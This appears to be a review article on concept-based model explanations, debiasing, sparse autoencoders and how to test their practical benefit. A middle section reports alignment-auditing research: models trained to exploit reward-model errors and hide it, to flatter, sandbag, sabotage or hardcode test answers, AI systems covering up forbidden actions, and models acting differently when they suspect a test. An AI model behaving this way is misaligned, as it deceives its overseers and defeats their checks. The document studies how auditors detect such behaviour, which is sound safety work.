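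Internal edits also vary in how well they work. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) replaced the part of a small model's activity that tracked race with an average over all races. This reduced racial bias in the model, Gemma 2B, by 57 percent for invented college applications and 38 percent for job applications. Several instructions to be fair increased the bias or made the model reject everyone.

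But when Nguyen and Tan presented the college applications as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the same edit cut the average acceptance rate from 41 to 4 percent. The bias score also fell, because the model now treated almost all applicants alike by rejecting them. Karvonen and Marks edited larger models at every layer, which may be why their edit carried over better.

A model can make fairer decisions while still encoding gender or race. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes edits that made Llama-2-7B prefer words for the other gender. After three common edits of this kind, new classifiers recovered the original gender with 89 to 99 percent accuracy, up from 78 percent before. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied a model that approved mortgages equally often for applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names.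 The model's internal activity still differed by race, and amplifying that difference reversed many decisions.

The method is closely related to concept activation vectors, but it is better described as a concept-based edit than as an explanation. Nobody has to read an explanation for it to work, and a rejected applicant learns nothing about why the model rejected her. The results of Karvonen and Marks support the idea that developers can use named directions to reduce a known bias, but not that showing people concepts makes decisions fairer.

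### Why bird photographs say little about discrimination

Researchers often test bias correction on images of birds. CBDebug, for example, raised worst-group accuracy for waterbirds photographed on land. This suggests that the method makes a model rely less on shortcuts such as the background, but it is weak evidence that the method would reduce discrimination against people.

Hiring labels can be unfair, because they record whom somebody chose to hire. A bird's species, by contrast, doesn't depend on the background of the photo, and an expert can check the label. In the admissions experiment, the black-box model was better than the criteria-based model at predicting the biased scores but worse at predicting the original ones. A developer who tested both models on past decisions would therefore have picked the more biased one.

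A developer can also ignore the background without losing anything relevant to the species. Concepts about people are harder to separate this way. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service, which could be both more common among women and a good reason to admit someone. Forcing a model to admit men and women in proportion to their numbers could then penalize the better-qualified group.

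Worst-group accuracy also treats all errors alike, but missing a melanoma is usually worse for a patient than sending her for an unnecessary biopsy. Useful evidence would include the rates of both errors for each group of patients. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports such rates for ordinary classifiers. For one classifier, the share of positive cases detected differed by 26 percentage points with patients sorted into three skin-tone groups, and by 35 points with six. A convincing test of a concept layer would compare such gaps in the same network with and without the layer.

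The concept scores need the same check. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that concepts defined from images mostly of majority-group patients may work less well for minorities. If the detector misses streaks more often on dark skin, the label predictor could apply the same rule to every patient's scores and still miss more melanomas in dark-skinned patients.

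For hiring, the basic figure is the share of each group that the model selects. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of matched resumes per model. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer generations of models, so a correction that works for one model may not work for its successor. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one bias can make others worse, so audits should check more than one attribute.

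A fair selection rate in a test does not show how people will decide when they use the model. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with simulated recommendations for equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. People's choices followed the recommendations closely, even when those were biased. The experiment did not test concept explanations, which might help a recruiter notice the bias or might make a biased recommendation more persuasive.

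There appears to be no field evidence that a concept layer has made real decisions fairer. Isley and colleagues came closest by using real applications for admission, but they added the bias themselves, and their model did not decide whom the program admitted.

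## Concepts found inside large language models

Karvonen and Marks could remove race and gender from a hiring model's internal activity because they knew which two concepts to look for. A developer who does not know which concepts her large language model has learned cannot list them by hand, because the model can write about almost anything. She needs a method that finds candidate concepts. The best-known is the sparse autoencoder, which was also used in the slider tool that Labarta and colleagues gave to eight experts.

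### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of thousands of numbers. Call this list a. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a into a longer list of feature values f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild a from those values:

f = max(0, W · a + b)

â = D · f + c.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize

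‖a − â‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalizes active features, with a strength λ that the developer sets. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the model's activity. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, so that training cannot reduce the penalty just by making the values smaller and the directions longer.

Suppose, for example, that a has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: "Spanish" with the direction (1, 0), "cooking" with (0, 1), and "Spanish recipe" with (0.6, 0.8). For one recipe in Spanish, a is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this exactly with a value of 3 for "Spanish" and 4 for "cooking", which add up to 7, or with a value of 5 for "Spanish recipe" alone. The penalty favors the second option because its total is lower. The "Spanish" feature is then zero on a text in Spanish, and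 a developer who relies on it will miss the recipe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) lists unpredictable gaps in coverage among the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

The features come without names. An analyst can name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share, but a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to name by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system in which language models write the names and help to score them. In a typical check, a language model is given only the proposed name and some new texts, and predicts which of them activate the feature. A good score means that the name predicts when the feature is active. Researchers have to test the feature's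 effect on the model's output separately, by turning the feature up or down.

### Choosing the names first

In a language model with a concept layer, the developer chooses the concepts first and then trains the scores to match them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) describes an earlier design in which GPT-4 scores each text on a list of concepts and a linear model learns to predict the label from the scores. Every text needs several calls to GPT-4, which limited the method to samples of 250 texts. Another design needs people to supply the concept labels. Sun and colleagues wanted a model that needs neither human labels nor GPT-4 calls for every text, and that can write text as well as classify it.

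Generating text through a list of named concepts is much harder than classifying it. A classifier of film reviews might need only a few dozen concepts, such as "dull plot" and "good acting". A model that writes has to choose every word, and no list short enough to read could contain enough information to choose between "the" and "a". Such a model has to write worse or get some of its information from outside the named concepts, much as the soft image models did on PartImageNet. A concept layer also has no score for a fault that nobody thought to list. A sparse autoencoder might reveal such a fault, if someone notices the right feature among millions and understands it.

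### A secret for investigators to find

Researchers can test this by training a fault into a model and asking investigators who don't know the fault to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues set up the best-known such test in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during training. According to this supposed study, all reward models share 52 preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, investigators must discover that the model is exploiting known errors in its reward model.

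*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded. Four teams are too few to compare tools, however, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the people with AI agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its features. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time. The agents tended to get stuck on their first ideas, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. These rates may be higher than the agents would achieve on a new puzzle, because Bricken and colleagues had developed the agents on the puzzle used to test them.

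They considered interpretability tools and the training-data search key to winning. But the sparse autoencoder helped only if it was trained on the same data as the faulty model. The agents failed when they used one trained on data that left out the fake study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the features may have been a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents. A developer who has those documents can search them directly.

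Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version of the test with the autoencoder trained only on general text. The autoencoder did not reliably help the agents, whatever other tools they had. It revealed features for single habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

Plain search worked well when the agents looked in the right data. Agents limited to data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately. Agents that could also search data from later stages did worse because they spent most of their time on that later data.

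Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. It also compresses the activity and rebuilds it, but uses a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of features. One copy of the language model writes a description of a, and another tries to rebuild a from the description. Both learn from the size of the error. Agents with this tool could find the root cause without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools.

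The tool did not help the agents find significantly more of the individual habits. Its success also depended on which layer it read, since a version trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The copy that wrote the descriptions started out as the faulty model and retained some information about the fake study, but a developer auditing her own model could use the same advantage. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued. That seems reasonable, but it makes their results harder to compare with those of Bricken and colleagues.

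### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

A tool that works on one planted fault may fail on others. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on invented documents describing the behavior. They then trained every model, either weakly or strongly, not to reveal its behavior when questioned.

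The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 investigations per set. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the behavior.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
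| Chat and many varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and 50 transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and edits to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. A second language model writes the varied prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well.

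Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. On average, tools that read or edit internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. The tools lowered the success rate by three to four points on models with stronger training against confessing.

The autoencoder did help in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. After seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example to show a tool working, so it is not typical. With two of the prompting tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model.

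Even a relevant feature did not always help the agent. Another model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is closely related to the cheating. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating.

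The test may underrate sparse autoencoders. The agent saw only features activated by 50 general prompts, which might not have included the relevant ones, and a more capable agent might have made better use of the features. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training leaves unusually clear traces inside a model, which should have favored tools that use the model's internals.

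Prompting also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another audit, where investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Auditing is easier when a model does not hide its behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly, and did not flag two harmless ones. Five models are too few to show how much any single tool contributed.

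### Comparisons with plain classifiers

Developers also want to detect known problems, such as users who intend to cause harm. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, much like a concept activation vector. A sparse autoencoder might improve on it by letting the classifier rely on a few meaningful features, which might make it work better on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

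In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and found that they performed worse than linear probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared the two methods on many datasets and found that sparse autoencoder features sometimes did better on a single dataset but worse on average. Adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve the results.

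Information theory makes this less surprising. The feature values f come entirely from the activity a, so they cannot contain more information about a label y than a does:

I(y; f) ≤ I(y; a).

Features can therefore help a classifier only by making the useful information easier to learn from a limited set of examples, and the classifier cannot use anything the autoencoder fails to capture.

One reply is that these experiments did not test the quality of the features. Even if an autoencoder found perfect concepts, a classifier that relied on a few of them might generalize no better than one that used all the activity. This is a fair objection to calling the features meaningless, but the linear probe is still the better choice for a developer who needs a detector, because it works better and takes less compute.

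A classifier is also arguably the wrong test, because someone has already decided what to detect, whereas sparse autoencoders are attractive because they suggest things to look for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* partly covers this use. The features at first seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and badly labeled data, but simple methods did about as well. The auditing experiments also tested discovery, and sparse autoencoders seldom helped.

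In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers still consider it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions of the method. They object, however, that most studies judge autoencoders by proxy measures, such as how accurately the autoencoders rebuild the model's activity.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team describes shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on practical safety problems. In February 2026, prompted by the number of negative results, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether sparse autoencoder features beat random baselines.

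Others now doubt that sparse autoencoders are necessary. Researchers adopted them largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence and that people can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models have short descriptions and behave predictably. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Reading neurons directly would avoid the errors of an autoencoder, but good descriptions of neurons are still only a proxy measure, and someone would have to show that they help auditors find more faults.

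### What developers report from their own models

The companies that train the largest models also use these tools on models they release. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to mainly seek a full understanding of neural networks, but now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only its output may miss more. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why.

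Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn internal activity into text, although Lindsey adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense. The natural language autoencoder, for example, rebuilt activity with a score between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activity and 1 is a perfect copy. Its descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, it got the general subject right but named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about themes were more reliable than details, and that true statements were more likely to recur from one word to the next. Readers can use both patterns as a guide, but neither guarantees that a particular statement is true.

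The clearest case of tracing a released model's behavior to a named feature is Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to give wrong answers to people who say they plan to do harm. Anthropic's researchers gave it 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traces the change to features that detect harm and a single feature for refusal, which together stop the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent.

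The researchers didn't need features to find the wrong answers, because they had designed the questions to produce them. They could also have told without features that the model could answer correctly, since it did so when nobody mentioned harm. The features explained how the model came to give wrong answers, and suppressing one of them supported the explanation. But this hardly provided a fix, because a developer might want the model to decline openly instead of answering wrongly, and suppressing refusal could make it help with the harm. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

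Features also helped explain a fault in Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found before release through automated tests of the model's behavior. In one test, a user asked the model to run a calculation with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite an instruction to report results accurately. The text descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, rather than trying to deceive the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked this with sparse autoencoder features. One feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

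Ordinary testing had found the fault but could not easily have separated these two explanations. They call for different responses, because a developer would worry much more about a model that plans to deceive people than about one that trusts its own arithmetic. Even so, the idea had come from the text descriptions, and the features confirmed it.

In a third case, the descriptions helped researchers trace a problem to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from slight evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

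This is close to what advocates of concept-based debugging promise, since the explanation pointed to a cause that somebody could correct. However, the explanation was free text rather than a named feature with a score. The answers were visibly in the wrong language, so a simpler method, a program that checked whether each training question and answer were in the same language, would probably also have found the faulty examples. Nobody compared the two methods, so it is unknown how much time the explanation saved, if any.

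Simple checks are less useful when a model's output shows no sign of the problem. For example, a model that suspects a safety test may behave better than it would with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 and counted a transcript as suspicious if any of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test. They counted 4 percent of ordinary coding conversations as suspicious, compared with more than 5 percent of transcripts in ten of the evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. When they rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the measured suspicion stayed the same or fell.

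These results suggest that the descriptions reflect something real, although nobody can check them against what the model "believed". They can also miss suspicion that is explicit in the model's written reasoning. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the written reasoning showed suspicion more often than the descriptions did, probably because the 50 samples covered only a small part of a very long answer.

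## How practical benefit could be measured

A hospital considering buying a model with a concept layer will want to know whether its doctors would miss fewer melanomas with it. Most published results can't be used to judge practical benefits like this, because they come from tasks that people don't need help with.

Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. Seventy-two of the papers used the same collection of bird photographs. The next most common were photographs of animals (22 papers) and of celebrities' faces (21). For five of the ten most popular datasets, including these three, the researchers could see no clear practical reason to correct a concept. Those five account for about three quarters of all uses of the ten. The other five are all medical and have other problems, such as missing labels and concepts on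 which experts may disagree.

Bird photographs are good enough for testing whether a score leaks information, but they reveal little about the practical benefit of a correction, because no practical decision depends on the species. Newer computed measures, such as those of Alshami and colleagues, don't measure this benefit either, because they are calculated without observing users.

Studies with people can also leave out the cases that matter most, those where the model is wrong. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers judged whether the concepts in an explanation were visible, described the image faithfully and had a clear causal link to the prediction. They saw only images that the models had classified correctly, so their ratings cannot show whether the explanations help people notice wrong answers.

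### Gain and work saved

Skirzyński and colleagues use gain to measure decision support and work saved to measure routine automation. Gain is the accuracy of the corrected concept model minus that of a black box:

Gain = P(f(t(g(x))) = y) − P(b(x) = y).

Here P is the share of cases in which the equation holds, b is the black box, g is the concept detector, f is the label predictor, and t corrects some of g's scores before they reach f.

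The formula doesn't account for the fact that a doctor can also overrule a black box. The fairer comparison is between a doctor using the concept model and the same doctor using the black box.

For work saved, let m be the number of concepts and |S(x)| the number that a person checks for case x:

WorkSaved = (share of cases settled) − (average of |S(x)| / m).

Suppose an office receives 100 forms, each with ten sections to check. The model settles 60 forms without help, so WorkSaved is 0.60. A clerk then checks three sections of each of the other 40 forms, which is 120 of the 1,000 sections, and this allows the model to settle 20 more forms. WorkSaved rises to 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. If the clerk then checks the other seven sections of the remaining 20 forms, which adds 140 checks, and the model settles eight more, WorkSaved falls to 0.88 − 0.26 = 0.62. The office would have saved more work by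 stopping after three sections.

The measure understates the saving on the last 12 forms. It counts them as still needing review from the beginning, although the clerk has already checked every section. If the answer depends only on the sections, she knows it regardless of the model's output, and the true saving is 1.00 − 0.26 = 0.74.

### Robots with known concepts

To find out when corrections help, Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of two imaginary kinds of robot, Glorps and Drents. They wrote the rule that distinguishes the two kinds, so they knew exactly which body parts mattered. A black-box network classified 88 percent of the robots correctly.

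They trained concept models on five lists of concepts. The first contained seven of the eight features in the rule, such as round heads and pointy feet. The second was the list that annotators would plausibly write after looking at the training pictures. It had concepts for the six foot shapes in those pictures but none for pointy feet in general, and the test robots had ten foot shapes. The other three lists used CLIP or a language model to choose or label the concepts.

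A program then picked the robots whose labels might change if their concepts were corrected, and corrected those concepts. The corrections were always right in one version, while in another they came from a simulated expert who was right 80 percent of the time on each concept. The table shows the accuracy of the standard concept bottleneck model, except for the last three lists, where it shows the accuracy of the model's label-free version.

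| Concepts | No corrections | All concepts corrected perfectly | All concepts corrected by the simulated expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Features annotators would list | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| The annotators' list, labeled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

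With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the concept model outperformed the black box by more than four points. With the annotators' list of concepts, it stayed about two points below the black box even after perfect corrections, because nobody can correct a concept that isn't on the list. It correctly classified 92 percent of the robots with familiar feet, but only 77 percent of those with new foot shapes. Three more elaborate kinds of concept model also did not outperform the black box with this list.

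The gain also depended on who made the corrections. With the right concepts and the simulated expert, accuracy was 88.6 percent after at most one correction per robot, about the same as the black box. It fell to 86.0 percent when the expert corrected everything. A benchmark that assumes perfect corrections could therefore show a benefit that would not occur in a clinic.

A corrector's average accuracy on concepts is not enough to predict how useful it will be. The simulated expert and a language model in the same role each got about 80 percent of the concepts right, but the expert achieved 42 percent of the improvement that perfect corrections brought, and the language model only 11 percent. The language model's mistakes were mostly about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the two correctors'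 results swapped too.

On the three machine-made lists, correct changes to the concept scores made the model less accurate. The researchers traced this to leakage by replacing the model's scores with the same scores rounded to present or absent. If a score meant that a robot probably had antennae, for example, they changed it to a firm yes. Rounding switched no concept between present and absent, yet accuracy fell by 11.3 points on the list labeled by CLIP, compared with 14.7 points for true corrections. On the other two lists, rounding and true corrections lowered accuracy equally. The model must therefore have been using the exact size of the scores, which any correction erases. Some of the lost information may have been uncertainty about the concept rather than information about something else, and the test cannot separate the two.

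Two smaller checks on real images gave similar results. On a set of skin lesions, correcting concepts that clinicians had labeled raised accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 percent. For a label-free model, correcting up to two concepts per image lowered accuracy from 69.7 to 60.0 percent. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model with human-labeled concepts from 39.6 to 70.6 percent and lowered that of a label-free model from 84.8 to 44.5 percent. The uncorrected label-free bird model was more accurate than the fully corrected human-labeled one, so someone who only wants to identify the species would do better to use it and ignore its concepts.

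The robot example also shows that a sensible-looking edit can backfire. The detector could not recognize knees, so the researchers forced the weight on knees to zero. The model became more accurate before corrections, but correcting every concept then added only one or two points instead of about eight. A developer who tested the model only before corrections would have missed this drawback and kept the edit.

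### Sudoku boards as routine paperwork

For the second use, Skirzyński and colleagues had models check whether 9-by-9 Sudoku boards with handwritten digits were valid. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and each of these 27 conditions is a concept. The models had to be right on 99 percent of the boards they classified and abstain on the rest.

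On sharp images, the standard concept model settled 79.8 percent of the boards without help, while the black box settled 2.6 percent. When people could check up to three rules on each board the model passed to them, WorkSaved rose to 81.9 percent. When they could check all 27, it fell to 74.5 percent. The label predictor had not fully learned that one broken rule makes a board invalid. It gave boards with two broken rules an average 0.89 probability of being valid, so many boards stayed unsettled no matter how many rules people checked. A person who had found a broken rule would have rejected the board.

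Small errors in concept detection had large effects. On blurry images, the detector's accuracy per concept fell from 97.5 to 92.3 percent, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25 to 59 percent. The model then settled only 58.8 percent of the boards by itself.

The difference between 80 and 3 percent is large, but the black box was a weak baseline. With only 600 boards to train on, the concept model learned from 27 labels per board and the black box from one. The concept model's design also grouped the digits by row, column and block in advance. Both models received their digits from a separate network that read the handwriting, so an office with this task could write a short program to apply the 27 rules to those digits instead of learning them from examples.

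The researchers expect the result to carry over to document checking, where many conditions must also hold at once. That seems plausible if the conditions are hard to program, such as whether a letter gives a reason for a late payment. They also warn that their figures may overestimate performance on real data. No people took part in either benchmark, and a person who checks rules for hours would make mistakes that the simulated checker did not.

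### Language models as judges of explanations

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models judge explanations instead. For *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) first collected human opinions to compare with the language models' judgments. Participants, mostly students, saw an image, its correct label and the predictions of two concept models, each with up to five of the concepts that contributed most to the prediction. They chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 pairs of explanations.

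Five language models that can read images then scored each explanation from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds up the scores and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1:

q = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ − 5) / 40.

For example, scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33 and give a q of 0.70. Scoring explanations separately avoids the order effects seen in direct comparisons, where swapping the order of two explanations changed the judges' preference in 17 to 33 percent of cases.

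Where people had a clear favorite, the five judges' combined ranking of the pair matched theirs 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This rose to 83.3 percent when all three people agreed. When ties were also counted, the match was 56.9 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for guessing. These figures may be slightly too high, because Karadag and colleagues chose the scale and the way of combining scores based on how well they matched the same human answers.

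People did not agree much with one another either. All three gave the same answer for only 31.4 percent of the pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 56.4 percent. Two people picked at random would therefore have agreed about half the time (0.314 + 0.564/3 = 0.50), which limits how closely a judge could match their opinions.

The agreement shows that the five judges can rank explanations roughly as these students would, but not that highly rated explanations are faithful. The judges saw the image and the list of concepts but not the model's computation, and their instructions defined faithfulness as whether the weights looked plausible. A list of sensible features could therefore score well even if those features had nothing to do with the prediction. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings don't prove faithfulness.

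It also doesn't establish that the explanation helps anyone decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) describes experiments in which people judged the nutritional content of meals with help from an AI system. When they only had to predict the system's answer, they did about equally well with two types of explanation. When they had to make the decision themselves, they preferred and trusted one type more. The researchers conclude that neither prediction tasks nor people's preferences reliably show how well people decide with a system's help. A language model that reproduced those preferences perfectly would therefore not reliably show this either.

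Plausible explanations can also mislead judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), changing the explanations while keeping the answers the same was enough to sway the judges. Other comparisons with people have also been discouraging. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert on 30 documents, and the estimates were too uncertain to rely on. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), no judge's scores correlated significantly with a user study. But the highest correlation was 0.50, which would have been significant in a sample of even modest size, so this is weak evidence against the judges.

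Ratings of explanations can be much more informative when raters are asked whether acting on the explanation would work, rather than whether its reasons are correct. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) compared these questions using explanations of why a system denied a request, and checked exactly whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. When three language models were asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a high rating, and the ratings hardly distinguished advice that worked from advice that did not. When they were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, one model rated a working explanation above a failing one 97 percent of the time, another 92 percent and the third only 67 percent, so the exact check was needed to find out which model to trust.

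Language models can also simulate users, rather than judge explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested 14 models as stand-ins for the participants in five studies of explanations, and found that agreement with the human results depended on the model and the task. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), simulated participants rated the accuracy of political headlines. Their ratings could show whether an effect existed and its direction, but not necessarily its size. A hospital needs to know the size to weigh the benefit against the cost of labeling concepts. Simulated users can still help choose which explanations to test on people. *ConSim* (2025), which uses them to evaluate concept-based explanations, recommends them for this purpose rather than as a replacement for human studies.

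### A debugging trial with hidden faults

In a trial of any of the three claims, the organizers should assign people to groups at random. Before recruiting anyone, they should also publish their choice of main outcome, the rules for excluding people and the planned analysis. Otherwise they could measure accuracy, trust, speed and confidence, and report whichever came out best.

For debugging, the organizers could train a dozen image classifiers and plant a fault in eight of them. Some faults should involve concepts a developer might list, such as snow behind wolves, and others something nobody would list, such as a hospital tag. Participants should be developers who would do this work in their jobs. They would know that some models have faults, but not which models or what kind.

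A study could compare three groups. The first would get the usual debugging tools, the second would get the same tools plus concept explanations, and the third would get the usual tools plus a search tool that doesn't use concepts, such as one that groups similar errors. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether a benefit came from the concept explanations or from having any extra tool. All three groups should have the same total time, including time spent learning the tools.

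The main outcome could be the share of planted faults that a developer describes correctly within two hours. Graders should not know which tools the developer had. Limiting the number of reports per model would stop developers from scoring well by listing every possibility. Reports on the four models without faults would show how often each tool leads developers to report faults that do not exist.

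Repair needs to be tested in a separate stage, in which the organizers tell all participants about the same fault. Some participants mark concepts as wrong, while others spend the same amount of time labeling images by background and then apply a standard correction. The organizers then compare the repaired models' worst-group accuracy on images that no participant has seen. Enouen and Galhotra did not make this comparison.

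Planted faults can be unusually obvious, so the organizers could include a few unpublished faults that researchers had found in real models. Concept bottleneck models are harder to evaluate because they differ from the black box in more than their explanations. Adding a group that uses the same bottleneck model with its concepts hidden would show whether a benefit comes from seeing the concepts or from having a different model.

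### Trials of decisions, appeals and fairness

A trial of decision support could start from the four conditions of Bogani and colleagues, but with doctors instead of online volunteers and the kind of case they normally see instead of sparrows. It should add two groups. One would see the label with a few sentences written by a colleague, since doctors might otherwise get that help. The other would see the label of the best available black box, which may be more accurate than the concept model. The main outcome would be the share of correct final decisions, with a heavier penalty for missing a melanoma than for ordering an unnecessary biopsy. The organizers would have to set that penalty in advance.

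In the sparrow study, attention checks excluded far more people from the unaided group, perhaps because these participants were not used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions hidden there. Bogani and colleagues then had to assign the last 151 recruits to particular groups to even out the numbers, although the results did not change when they left those people out. A trial should use checks that are equally easy to notice in every group, and its main analysis should include everyone who could change concepts, whether or not they did.

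Appeals need a different design. Volunteers could play loan applicants with invented files, some containing a mistake that led to a wrongful refusal. They would receive the decision alone, a short explanation from a bank clerk, or a concept explanation, and then write an appeal. A reviewer who doesn't know which of these they received would rule on it. The main outcome would be the share of wrongful refusals overturned, but the organizers should also count appeals against correct refusals, which take up everybody's time. They could also test the explanations directly by making the suggested change in the file and running the model again.

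To measure fairness, researchers should train several copies of the same network, some with a concept layer, some without one, and some with a standard bias correction instead. The test cases need correct answers that do not come from past decisions. Biopsy results would work for skin lesions, and a new panel could judge job applicants from files without names.

Recruiters or doctors would then each use one of the versions, assigned at random. The test should include them because they may overrule recommendations more readily for one group than for another. The main outcome would be the gap between groups in missed cases and false alarms. This gap can also shrink because the model becomes less accurate for the group it used to work better for, so the organizers should state in advance how much loss of accuracy they will accept for each group.

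### Measures after release

A trial lasts hours or weeks, while a hospital may use a model for years and update it several times. Four measures would show whether the benefits last:

- *Time to find a fault* runs from the day a fault enters the model to the day somebody confirms it.
- *Recurrence after repair* is the share of repaired faults that return within a fixed period, such as six months.
- *Successful appeals* are best expressed as the share of wrong decisions that appeals overturn.
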